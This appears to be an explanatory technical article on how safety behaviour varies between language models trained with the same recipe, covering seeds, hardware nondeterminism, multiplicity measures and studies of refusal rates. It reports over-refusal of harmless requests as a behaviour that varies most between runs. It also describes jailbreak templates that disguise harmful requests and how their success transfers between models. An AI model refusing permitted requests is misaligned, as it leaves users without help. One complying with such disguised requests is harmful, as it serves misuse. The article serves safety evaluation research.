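# Setting tolerances for how much safety behavior may vary between equally valid AI models

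## Why models trained the same way behave differently

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and its output depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. An algorithm sets these weights during training. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over billions of words produces a model that can write, answer questions and, with further training, turn down requests that its developer considers harmful.

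Training involves chance, so a developer who trains twice on the same data with the same method gets two models with different weights. Their overall scores are usually close, but one may refuse a request that the other answers, or they may lean different ways on a question of values. If both pass every acceptance test the developer set, they count as equally valid, because those tests give no reason to prefer either. Someone still has to decide how much the models' safety behavior may differ, measure how much it does, and vouch for the result to others.

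### From recipe to checkpoint

A training run is one execution of training, and it produces one model. The recipe is everything the developer fixes before the run: the data, the architecture, the training method and its settings. A checkpoint is the saved weights of one model. Developers test and deploy checkpoints, although they often speak as if they had tested the recipe.

Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, which takes most of the computing time, the model learns from a huge body of general text. In post-training, it learns to assist, to refuse and to follow rules. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide a small, fully open example in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with models that have one billion weights, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). These base models can continue a text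 but have not been trained to decline requests. The team then applied supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, including examples of how to handle harmful requests. Next, they used direct preference optimization, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable. The recipe they copied also has two later stages of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which they left out because those stages add no safety data.

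A number called the seed determines a training run's random choices. In pretraining, it usually sets both the random initial weights and the order in which the model reads the data. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so in the experiments of Chang and colleagues, a post-training seed sets only the order of the examples.

### What a new seed changes

PolyPythias, a collection of models from 2025, lets researchers see how a new pretraining seed changes a language model. It adds 45 runs to the older Pythia suite, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each of these sizes now has ten runs of the same recipe. The seed sets both the order of the training data and the initial weights. To separate these effects, the collection also includes three runs at 160 million weights that change only the data order and three that change only the initial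 weights.

Most of these runs progressed similarly, with scores rising at the same stages of training. But in two of the ten runs at the largest size, training error spiked and test scores dropped suddenly, even though those two followed the same recipe as the other eight. A developer who picked three of those ten runs at random would have a 47% chance of missing both outliers.

Even among runs without such accidents, a single score can vary a good deal. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a temporary dip during training in accuracy on sentences where a name occurs twice, across nine of the 160-million-weight runs. The dip appears in all nine, so it looks like a property of the recipe, but its size depends on the run. Accuracy at the lowest point ranges from 14.7% in one run to 36.3% in another. The range is 19.3% to 36.3% among the three runs that differ only in data order, and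 27.3% to 35.7% among the three that differ only in initial weights. Three runs of each kind are too few to tell whether data order or initial weights matter more.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed the differences between seeds through training. At each point in a text a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The team compared these probabilities between two runs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

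KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · log [ p(s) / q(s) ],

where p and q are the probabilities that the two runs give to token s, and the sum covers all tokens. It is zero if the runs agree exactly, and it grows as one run favors tokens that the other rates as unlikely. They averaged it over pairs from five seeds at each size and over 4,662 tokens of text held out from training.

The runs pass through four phases. Up to about step 16, they resemble each other because none has learned anything and each gives all tokens about equal probability. Between steps 16 and 256, they grow sharply more alike as each learns how frequent each word is. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they move sharply apart as each begins to use the surrounding context in its own way. After that, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, and the smallest end training about as far apart as they began.

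These models are small by present standards and none had learned to refuse anything, so the study doesn't measure differences in safety behavior. It also tested only five model sizes, all below half a billion weights, which is not enough to show whether runs of much larger models reconverge so far that the problem becomes trivial. One finding that matters for any acceptance test is that two runs can improve by the same amount while becoming less alike. The models' prediction error fell steadily throughout training, including the steps in which the runs were moving apart. Runs agree well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but poorly on nouns, verbs and rare tokens. On rare tokens, they finish further apart than they started. An average over ordinary text will hide most of this variation.

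### Why the same seed can give a different model

Training runs that use the same seed often still produce different models because of how computers add. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

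Training consists largely of very long sums. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of this work, may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a pattern particular to the hardware. The order can also vary between runs on the same machine, when parallel lanes add to the same total in whatever order they finish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, identifies this varying order as the typical cause of nondeterminism in training. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation for the widely used training library PyTorch, states that complete reproducibility is not guaranteed across releases or platforms, and that results may differ between a GPU and an ordinary processor even with identical seeds. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility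 for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), 1,000 repeats of one tiny training job, each taking about a fifth of a second, produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

A difference in the last digit of a single weight can grow during training, as Summers and Dinneen (2021) showed in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a small image classifier twice with all randomness fixed, but in the second run they changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training they were nearly equal again, at 90.0% and 90.12%. Models with similar accuracy can still give different answers, however. Summers and Dinneen also trained 100 models for each source of randomness and compared their answers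 image by image. Models that differed only through nondeterminism in a low-level GPU library disagreed on 10.5% of test images, almost as many as the 10.7% for models with entirely different initial weights. The source of the initial difference hardly matters, because training is unstable and can amplify even tiny differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that moving to another type of GPU also leaves overall accuracy similar but makes individual predictions very different.

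The timing of the disturbance matters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, disturbed one copy and trained both with identical data order and arithmetic. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions. The effect faded quickly as training went on, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. Summers and Dinneen had seen the effect fade more slowly, with variability almost as high when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes through the training data. However, their randomness continued to the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once, which may explain part of the difference.

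Post-training starts from a pretrained network, so a new post-training seed should change a model less than a new pretraining run, but this is only a reasonable default assumption. Kwok and colleagues found that stability varied greatly between tasks, and that more pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable. The second finding is in tension with the forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*. The post conjectures that the largest models stop pretraining long before their weights settle, so the outcome of fine-tuning them depends on accidents such as data order, and that longer pretraining would remove this dependence. It relies on results from smaller models, and its author acknowledges writing it quickly.

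Engineers can make training repeat exactly if they accept slower training. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, the same result to the last bit on different kinds of hardware. They trained a one-billion-weight model reproducibly by forcing every sum into a fixed order, which took about five times as long as an optimized conventional setup. Determinism now slows training less than it used to. DeepSeek reports deterministic training components with minimal loss of speed.

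Exact repetition is valuable for finding faults and proving how a developer made a particular model, but it does little to address variation. A deterministic run reproduces one of the models that the recipe could have produced, without showing whether that model is typical. Reusing the seed also doesn't preserve the behavior once the arithmetic changes. When Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models again from its own seed on other machines, the resulting models were barely more like the original than models from a new seed would have been. Developers also seldom want an identical model. They retrain because they have corrected some data or changed a setting, and the changed recipe won't reproduce the old model.

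### Three kinds of variation

Differences between runs are easy to confuse with two other kinds of variation that show up in the same test results.

The same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, because most systems choose each token partly at random, in proportion to its probability. Chang and colleagues therefore collected 20 responses from every model to every prompt. Always taking the most probable token reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. When *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated its test this way, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical, and the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. The cause is again the order in which the machine adds numbers, which depends on the other requests it is processing at the same time.

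A model's behavior also varies with the prompt. It may refuse a plain request for a dangerous recipe but comply when the same request is presented as part of a story. A test with different prompts would have given the same checkpoint a different score.

Between-run variation consists of real differences between models from different runs of one recipe. It is what remains when the prompts are the same and each model has answered them often enough for chance in the answers to average out. Of the three kinds of variation, it is the only one that needs the kind of tolerance discussed here, since the other two are noise to subtract. A laboratory that puts 100,000 prompts to one checkpoint can measure that checkpoint's behavior very closely, but it has still observed only one run and cannot learn from further prompts what a second run would have done.

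### Five runs of one recipe

In an invented example, a developer trains five models with the same recipe but different seeds, then gives them all the same large set of harmful requests. Their harmful-compliance rates, meaning the share of those requests that each model answers instead of refusing, are 1.2%, 1.6%, 1.8%, 2.2% and 3.2%. The mean is 2.0% and the standard deviation is 0.76 percentage points. All five models pass the developer's other tests. A spread of this size is realistic. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two versions of an eight-billion-weight model, fine-tuned with the same recipe but different seeds, differed by as much as 2.3 points in their rate of harmful responses.

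Suppose for the moment that the five figures are exact. Whether they are acceptable depends on what the developer wants to promise.

The promise may be that no model that reaches users will exceed a certain limit. With a limit of 4%, all five hypothetical models qualify. With a limit of 3%, the last one fails, and the developer can discard it and deploy any of the others. This promise applies to each model by itself, so how the five compare with one another is irrelevant.

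A tolerance may instead concern the difference between two models. A hospital that has built and tested a service on the 1.2% model will want to know whether its replacement behaves the same. If the replacement is the 3.2% model, harmful answers become more than two and a half times as frequent, although both models satisfy the 4% limit. Here the developer also needs a margin, the largest difference between models that is too small to matter, because a single limit on each model does not set one.

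The promise may instead cover future models, because the developer retrains every few months or publishes a recipe for others to run. A sixth run could have a higher rate than any of the five, and the example doesn't show whether 3.2% is an ordinary result or a rare one. More runs would help, but they are expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a study that pretrained ten models of seven billion weights each, using about 15,000 hours of GPU time per run, and companies now deploy much larger models. Developers will therefore have to base any promise about the next run on very few earlier ones.

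## How disagreement among equally valid models is defined and measured

A developer who wants to limit how far models may differ first needs to define which models count as equally valid and what counts as a difference between them. Researchers have defined both, mainly for models that sort cases into a few classes, such as image classifiers and credit-scoring systems. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) notes in a discussion of clinical decisions that the subject goes by several names. Of these, this section uses "underspecification" for a property of a training recipe and its tests, and "predictive multiplicity" for the resulting disagreement on individual cases.

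### Underspecification and stress tests

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but aren't used in training. If the models behave differently in other settings, nothing in the pipeline favors the ones that behave well.

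The paper's simplest example is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can only be used to estimate that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early data equally well. But the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% with the first pair and about 5% with the second. The fitting procedure can return either pair, depending on where it starts searching.

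A more familiar failure occurs when every model learns the same misleading pattern from the training data. Photographs of skin cancers, for example, may contain a surgeon's ink marks, and any model that fits them well will rely on the ink. Retraining helps distinguish this problem from underspecification. If every run has the same defect, the data are the likely cause, whereas defects that differ between runs suggest underspecification.

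D'Amour and colleagues use three types of stress test to detect disagreement among equally valid models. A stratified test compares performance across groups within the data. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as blurred images. A contrastive test changes one input in a way that should not affect the output and checks whether it does. For refusals, a stratified test could compare languages, a shifted test could wrap a harmful request in a story, and a contrastive test could change only the name of the person asking.

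The procedure is to train several models that differ only in something arbitrary, usually the seed, confirm that their held-out scores are nearly equal, and then run the stress tests. The team checked whether the stress scores varied meaningfully and whether the variation reflected systematic differences between models. They also checked whether held-out scores predicted stress scores, since the developer could then pick the model with the best held-out score.

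Fifty runs of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Two runs disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Accuracy on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so comparing average scores would have missed nearly all of that disagreement.

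D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test set. Scores varied far more on most of the stress tests, including tests built so that shared words or the word "not" would mislead a model that relied on shortcuts. On one such test, the rank correlation with standard accuracy was 0.07, so choosing the most accurate model would have been little better than choosing at random. The random seed used in pretraining still affected results after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that a stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, and that a claim about a training method requires testing models trained with several seeds.

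One remedy is to add the required behavior to the criteria for choosing a model. Because many models do equally well on held-out data, a developer can often add this requirement without losing accuracy. In one case, a model that predicted kidney injury relied partly on the time of day at which hospitals recorded tests. A version trained without the timestamps predicted equally well on held-out data. Averaging many models is a weaker remedy, since some of them may lack the required behavior.

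However, an added test constrains only the behavior it covers. Scores on the BERT stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so passing one was weak evidence of passing the others. Ganesh (2023), in *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, applied several added requirements at once to image classifiers, and the remaining models still differed in ways that none of the requirements covered. Developers should therefore include every behavior they can name in the acceptance tests and also measure how much the passing models still disagree.

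### Which models belong in the comparison

The set of models that perform about equally well is called the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define it around a reference model h₀, usually the one that the developer would deploy:

S(ε) = { h : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε }.

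Here R is the error rate, and ε is the most a model's error rate may exceed the reference model's for it to belong to the set. ε determines which models are compared and is separate from any tolerance for differences in their safety behavior. The condition has no lower limit, so models that outperform the reference also belong. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) instead uses ε for the highest total loss allowed, where loss is the chosen measure of a model's error. Readers therefore need the definition to interpret a value of ε.

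Marx and colleagues suggest setting ε from the uncertainty in the performance estimate. If a model is right on 90% of 1,000 test cases, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.9 points either side, so excluding another model for being one point worse would be hard to justify. Four times as many cases would halve the interval and allow a smaller ε.

A language model has to pass many tests, so a single error rate is not enough to show that two models are equally valid. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, extend the definition to several measures, each with its own threshold. Two models belong to the same set if they are close on every measure, and they exhibit multiplicity if they also differ by more than a set amount on some further measure. Of these definitions, this is the closest to "passes every acceptance test", but because it compares models in pairs,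 two models can each be close to a third without being close to each other. With a threshold of 0.5 points, for example, a model scoring 90.4% belongs with one scoring 90.0% and with one scoring 90.8%, but those two do not belong together. Judging each model against fixed pass marks avoids this problem.

The set of valid models can also be defined to include every model that would pass the acceptance tests, or only those that the training recipe tends to produce. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) argues that models can be equally valid because the same justified procedure produced them, even if their scores differ. On that view, the two Pythia runs whose training error spiked are as valid as the other eight. Under the definition used here, they count only if they pass the acceptance tests. How often a recipe produces a failing model is still worth reporting separately.

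The Rashomon set contains models that ordinary retraining would rarely find. Hsu and Calmon searched for them by adjusting a trained network's weights to push one prediction as far as possible while keeping the overall loss low. This search revealed more disagreement than 100 training runs with random initial weights. Retraining with new seeds is the right way to sample models for a promise about the next training run. The wider search matters if someone might look for a model that passes a test without having the quality the test is meant to measure, a risk that Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi discuss.

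### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues measure disagreement in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the reference. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases that could change if the developer replaced the reference with one other model. For n cases x₁ to xₙ,

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h of 1[ h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) ],

discrepancy = max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) ].

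The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the two models disagree and 0 when they agree. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. For ambiguity, the maximum can come from a different model in each case, while for discrepancy it must come from one model across all cases, so discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity.

Suppose three models each respond once to the same ten prompts:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompts 5–7 | Prompts 8–10 | Refusal rate |
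|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | refuses | answers | refuses | answers | refuses | answers | 50% |
| Model A | answers | refuses | refuses | answers | refuses | answers | 50% |
| Model B | refuses | answers | answers | refuses | refuses | answers | 50% |

Model A differs from the reference on prompts 1 and 2, in opposite directions, and Model B does the same on prompts 3 and 4. Both models therefore have the same refusal rate as the reference, and a test that compared only refusal rates would find no difference. At least one model differs from the reference on four of the ten prompts, so ambiguity is 40%. Neither model differs on more than two, so discrepancy is 20%.

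The choice of reference also matters. Models A and B disagree on four of the ten prompts, so a customer who moves from A to B sees 40% of decisions change, twice the discrepancy. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) uses two measures that need no reference. Arbitrariness is the share of cases on which at least two models in the set conflict, here 40%. Pairwise disagreement is the share of model pairs that conflict on a given case, which averages 27% over the ten prompts.

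These measures can be large even when accuracy hardly varies. On a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for over 17% of people. Ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one model within that 1%, was 44%.

For decisions with two possible outcomes, they also prove that discrepancy is at most 2R(h₀) + ε. When two models disagree, one must be wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the reference model is wrong on 2% of cases and ε is 1%, no model in the set can change more than 5% of decisions. The limit holds only for the cases tested, and only if each has a correct answer.

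Arbitrariness is the share of prompts on which at least two models conflict. By the same reasoning, the five invented harmful-compliance rates are consistent with any value from 2% to 10%. Suppose that each model responds once to each prompt and should refuse every one. If the models' failures overlap as much as possible, 3.2% of prompts get an answer from at least one model and 1.2% get one from all five, so the models conflict on 2%. If no two models fail on the same prompt, they conflict on 1.2 + 1.6 + 1.8 + 2.2 + 3.2 = 10%. Only the results for individual prompts can narrow this range.

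Ambiguity can only stay the same or rise as more models join the comparison, so figures from five runs and fifty runs are not directly comparable. Hsu and Calmon note that any estimate from part of the Rashomon set is an underestimate. The shortfall can be small. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of models came close to the ambiguity of a set of roughly two million, provided that the small set covered every important source of variation. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that ambiguity reached about 50% among models of similar accuracy but rose little more once ε was moderately large. These results are encouraging for developers who can do only a few runs, but they come from classification tasks and do not establish that five runs of a large language model are enough.

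### Rashomon capacity

Ambiguity and discrepancy treat every decision as all or nothing. Suppose one model has a 49% probability of refusing a prompt and another has 51%. If the label is whichever outcome is more probable, the two models count as opposites although they behave almost identically. Hsu and Calmon devised Rashomon capacity to compare the probabilities themselves. For a case x, it is

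m(x) = 2^C, where C = max over P of min over q of Σₕ P(h) · KL( h(x) ‖ q ).

Here h(x) is the list of probabilities that model h gives to the possible outcomes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 2. Start by giving each model a weight P(h). Then find the central distribution q that has the smallest weighted average divergence from the models' own distributions. That average measures how spread out the models are. Finally, choose the weights that make the spread as large as possible. (For an infinite set, the sum becomes an average over the set.)

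Capacity lies between 1 and the number of possible outcomes. A value of 1 means that all models give identical probabilities. With two outcomes, a value of 2 means that one model is certain of the first and another is certain of the second. Hsu and Calmon compare a set of three models, which give one outcome probabilities of 45%, 50% and 60%, with a set of two models, which give it 85% and 10%. The first set has a capacity of about 1.01 and the second about 1.37, so having more models does not by itself mean more disagreement. Capacity is hard to interpret because, as Hsu and Calmon acknowledge, large differences in probability can produce small values. The two models in the second set differ by 75 percentage points, but their capacity is still nearer to 1 than to 2. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting both probabilities and final decisions.

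The developer must usually estimate a language model's probability of refusal by sampling its responses. With 20 responses to a prompt that the model refuses half the time, the standard error is 11 percentage points. Capacity gives most weight to the most extreme models, so this noise can raise it even when the models do not actually disagree.

### Stable scores and unstable answers

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) distinguish two effects of changing the fine-tuning seed in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. The macro effect is the spread of an overall score across seeds. The micro effect is the variation in answers to individual cases. They measure it by consistency, which is the share of cases on which two models give the same answer, averaged over all pairs of models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks.

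On BoolQ, a task made up of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.05%, with a standard deviation across seeds of under half a point. Yet two models disagreed on 5.2% of the questions on average. Both were right on 82.4%, and both gave the same wrong answer on 12.3%. High consistency therefore does not prove good behavior, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. For example, five models would be perfectly consistent if they all answered the same dangerous request.

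Zhou and colleagues' formula for spread divides by the number of runs, which understates the spread when there are few runs. For the five invented rates, this formula gives 0.68 points. The usual correction is to divide by one less than the number of runs, which gives the 0.76 points quoted earlier.

Measuring consistency directly requires training several models, but Hamman and colleagues propose a way to estimate it from one. They fine-tuned language models to classify records, such as credit applications, written out as text. To test a prediction, they slightly shift the model's numerical representation of the input many times. They take the average probability of the predicted class and subtract the average change in that probability. A high score means that the model is confident and remains so under these small shifts. This score tracked actual disagreement between fine-tuned models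 better than confidence alone, because a model could be very confident about a case on which a model trained with a different random seed gave the opposite answer.

They also prove that, under assumptions about how fine-tuning runs vary, predictions that score high enough will probably stay the same after a new run. Banerjee and colleagues object that existing consistency measures can classify unstable cases as stable, and they combine several models instead. A measure based on one model could help a developer find prompts to test more closely, but it does not show how much the next run will differ.

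### What changes when the output is text

A classifier usually gives one label per case, but a language model picks its tokens partly at random, so even two identical models will appear to disagree. If each refuses a prompt with probability p, a response from one and a response from the other will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5.

The remedy is to measure how often each model disagrees with itself and subtract the average. For two models that refuse with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the calculation is

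[ p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) ] − [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] = (p₁ − p₂)².

If two models show a given behavior on a prompt with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, single responses from the two conflict 42% of the time. Two responses from the same model conflict 18% of the time for the first model and 48% for the second, an average of 33%. The remaining 9 percentage points are the square of the 0.3 difference between the probabilities, and only this part is due to the difference between the models. To estimate it, a tester needs at least two responses from each model to each prompt.

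Text responses can also differ without one being wrong. Two refusals may share few words, and two different answers to a medical question may both be good. *Beyond One Output* (2026) therefore compares whole distributions of responses in open-ended tasks. For a safety tolerance, it is usually more practical to have a judge label each response, for example as "refused", "partly answered" or "answered", and apply the measures above to the labels. The result depends on the choice of labels. Using only two would treat a curt refusal and a refusal that directs the user to a crisis line as the same behavior, while using twenty may count harmless differences in style as disagreement.

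*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) shows that where models disagreed most, very different responses could all pass a check against the developer's written rules. Three leading models acting as judges agreed only moderately on whether responses followed those rules, so some apparent disagreement between models may come from the judge. The study compared different models, so its figures don't measure the effect of a new seed.

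The loss and ε also need to be reconsidered for language models. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes that models are equally good only with respect to a chosen performance measure. Error in predicting the next token is a poor measure for a language model, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that it can fall while runs grow less alike. Acceptance tests are a better basis, but the amount of disagreement measured then depends on the pass marks. With a harmful-compliance limit of 4%, all five invented models qualify and their rates span 2.0 percentage points. With a limit of 2%, only three qualify and the span shrinks to 0.6 points, although the recipe is unchanged. A report on multiplicity should therefore state the tests, the pass marks and how many runs failed.

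### Multiplicity sheets

Ganesh proposes a reporting format called a multiplicity sheet, a set of tables for one measure of performance. Each table lists seeds along one axis and values of a training setting, such as the learning rate, along the other, and each cell gives one model's score. The margins give the largest difference along each row and column, showing whether the seed or the setting matters more. A single number gives the largest difference across the whole sheet. To make sheets for different qualities comparable, Ganesh converts each quality into accuracy under some changed condition, such as accuracy on images that an attacker has altered by a fixed amount.

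In the main case study, classifiers guessed the perceived gender of people in photographs. Overall accuracy ranged from 92.05% to 93.17%, a difference of 1.12 points. On photographs of Asian people, the smallest racial group considered, the largest difference was 3.24 points, and the seed had more influence than any training setting. For older Asian people, accuracy ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%, a spread that could not be inferred from the overall range.

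A sheet for refusals could follow the same plan, with seeds along one axis and post-training settings along the other. Plain requests, disguised requests and harmless requests that the model should answer would each have a separate sheet. The largest difference is a flawed basis for setting tolerances because it tends to grow with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 2.3 standard deviations for five runs and 4.5 for fifty, so a developer who trains more models would seem to have a less stable recipe. Readers can avoid this problem by calculating the standard deviation from the individual scores in the sheet.

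## How much refusals and harmful answers vary between training runs

Two models trained with the same recipe can differ in how often they answer harmful requests and in which ones they answer. These differences have partly separate causes, so a developer who sets a tolerance needs a figure for each. Chang and colleagues measured both. They knew of no earlier study that had pretrained a model more than once on the same data, given each resulting model the same safety training, and compared what the models refused.

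### Which harmful requests a model answers

Chang and colleagues took their pretrained models from DataDecide, a public collection that covers 25 pretraining datasets. For each dataset, they used three one-billion-weight models that differ only in their pretraining seed. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing the post-training seed, which produced 150 models from 25 recipes. Each model then responded 20 times to each of 3,212 prompts that disguise a harmful request. The team used WildGuard, a model that recognizes refusals, to judge the responses. A model's harmful-compliance rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that WildGuard did not label as refusals.

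To compare two models, the team calculated the Pearson correlation between their lists of rates. It equals 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt, and 0 if they show no linear relationship. Because one model's answers to the same prompt vary, as *The Instability of Safety* (2025) also found, even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. A standard correction removes this effect:

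corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ · ρ₂),

where r is the raw correlation and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is the correlation between the rates from one half of its responses and those from the other half, adjusted upward because the full set is twice as large. In one group of twelve models, pairs built on the same pretraining run had a raw correlation of 0.930. With reliabilities of about 0.945, the corrected value is 0.930 / 0.945, or 0.984.

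| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Correlation after removing shared difficulty | Chance that a reliable failure of one model is also one of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and dataset | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| Dataset only | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

A new post-training seed hardly changes which prompts a model answers. A new pretraining run lowers the correlation between two models' rates by 0.173 (95% interval 0.167 to 0.179), and a new dataset lowers it by only another 0.032. This order holds for all 25 datasets. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one model's rates that is predictable from the other's, which is 97% for two models built on one pretraining run, 66% for two runs on the same data and 61% for runs on different data. Repeating pretraining on the same data therefore changes which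 prompts a model answers nearly as much as pretraining on new data.

Even the 0.811 overstates how alike two runs are. Two unrelated models would agree to some extent, because almost any model refuses certain requests and gives harmful answers to certain wordings. Part of the prompt set combines 300 requests with 91 standard templates, so the team could estimate and subtract the average effect of each request and each template on each model. After this subtraction, the correlation was 0.946 within a pretraining run but only 0.421 between runs on the same data.

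The last column of the table covers prompts that a model answers at least 90% of the time. If a developer lists these prompts for an old model and tests them on a model from a new pretraining run, about 40% will fall below that threshold, even if the new model is no safer overall. The new model still answers most of these prompts, but less often. On the 10% of prompts where a model fails most often, a model from another run on the same data fails about 7% less often. Complete reversals between runs, in which one model answers at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%, occur on about 0.2% of prompts (seven of the 3,212).

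Template rankings carry over less well between models. The template with the highest success rate on one model also had the highest rate on the other in 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training seed, but in just 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. A red team (people who search for a model's failures) would therefore have to repeat much of its work after a new pretraining run.

These patterns are too consistent to be noise. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and tried to identify its run by comparing only its harmful-compliance rates with those of the models that had the other post-training seed. They identified all 75 correctly, and with 50 randomly chosen prompts they were correct 98% of the time.

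The judge could have exaggerated the agreement within a pretraining run, since it would make the same mistakes on two models that write nearly identical responses. To check, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's labels. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher within a pretraining run than between runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 higher with the judge's labels. The human labels confirm that the pretraining run matters, but the size of its effect remains uncertain.

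### How often a model answers them

The correlation between two models' answer rates doesn't depend on their overall levels. If one model answers three prompts 10%, 30% and 50% of the time and another answers them 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, the correlation is exactly 1, although the second model's average is 20 points higher. A cause that shifts a model's rates on all prompts by the same amount therefore changes its average but not the correlation.

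The pretraining dataset seems to have much more influence on how often a model fails than on which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in the models' average harmful-compliance rates to the dataset, 32% to the pretraining run within a dataset and 19% to the post-training seed.

These shares are rough estimates, with 95% intervals of 12% to 70% for the dataset, 16% to 59% for the pretraining run and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed, so even their order is uncertain. One dataset strongly influences the result, contributing about half of the squared spread among the 25 dataset averages. By the judge's labels, its models answered 66% of the time on average, while the averages for the other 24 datasets lay between 46% and 58%.

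The shares also depend on the judge and the prompts. The table uses the judges' labels without correction, which changes the first set of shares slightly:

| Prompts and judge | Dataset | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests, WildGuard | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Disguised harmful requests, Qwen3Guard | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Plain harmful requests, WildGuard | 62% | 29% | 9% |
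| Harmless requests, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

When a second model, Qwen3Guard, labels the refusals, the pretraining run rather than the dataset accounts for the largest share of the variance. Chance in training (the pretraining run and post-training seed together) accounts for 77% of it instead of 49%.

The last row covers over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The pretraining run is the main source of variation here, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between runs, compared with 2.7 for disguised harmful requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, changing the fine-tuning seed also affected over-refusal more than harmful responses. Harmful responses changed by at most 2.3 points, while over-refusal changed by as much as 8.0 points on one test and 6.5 on another. A tolerance that covers only harmful answers may therefore miss the behavior that varies most.

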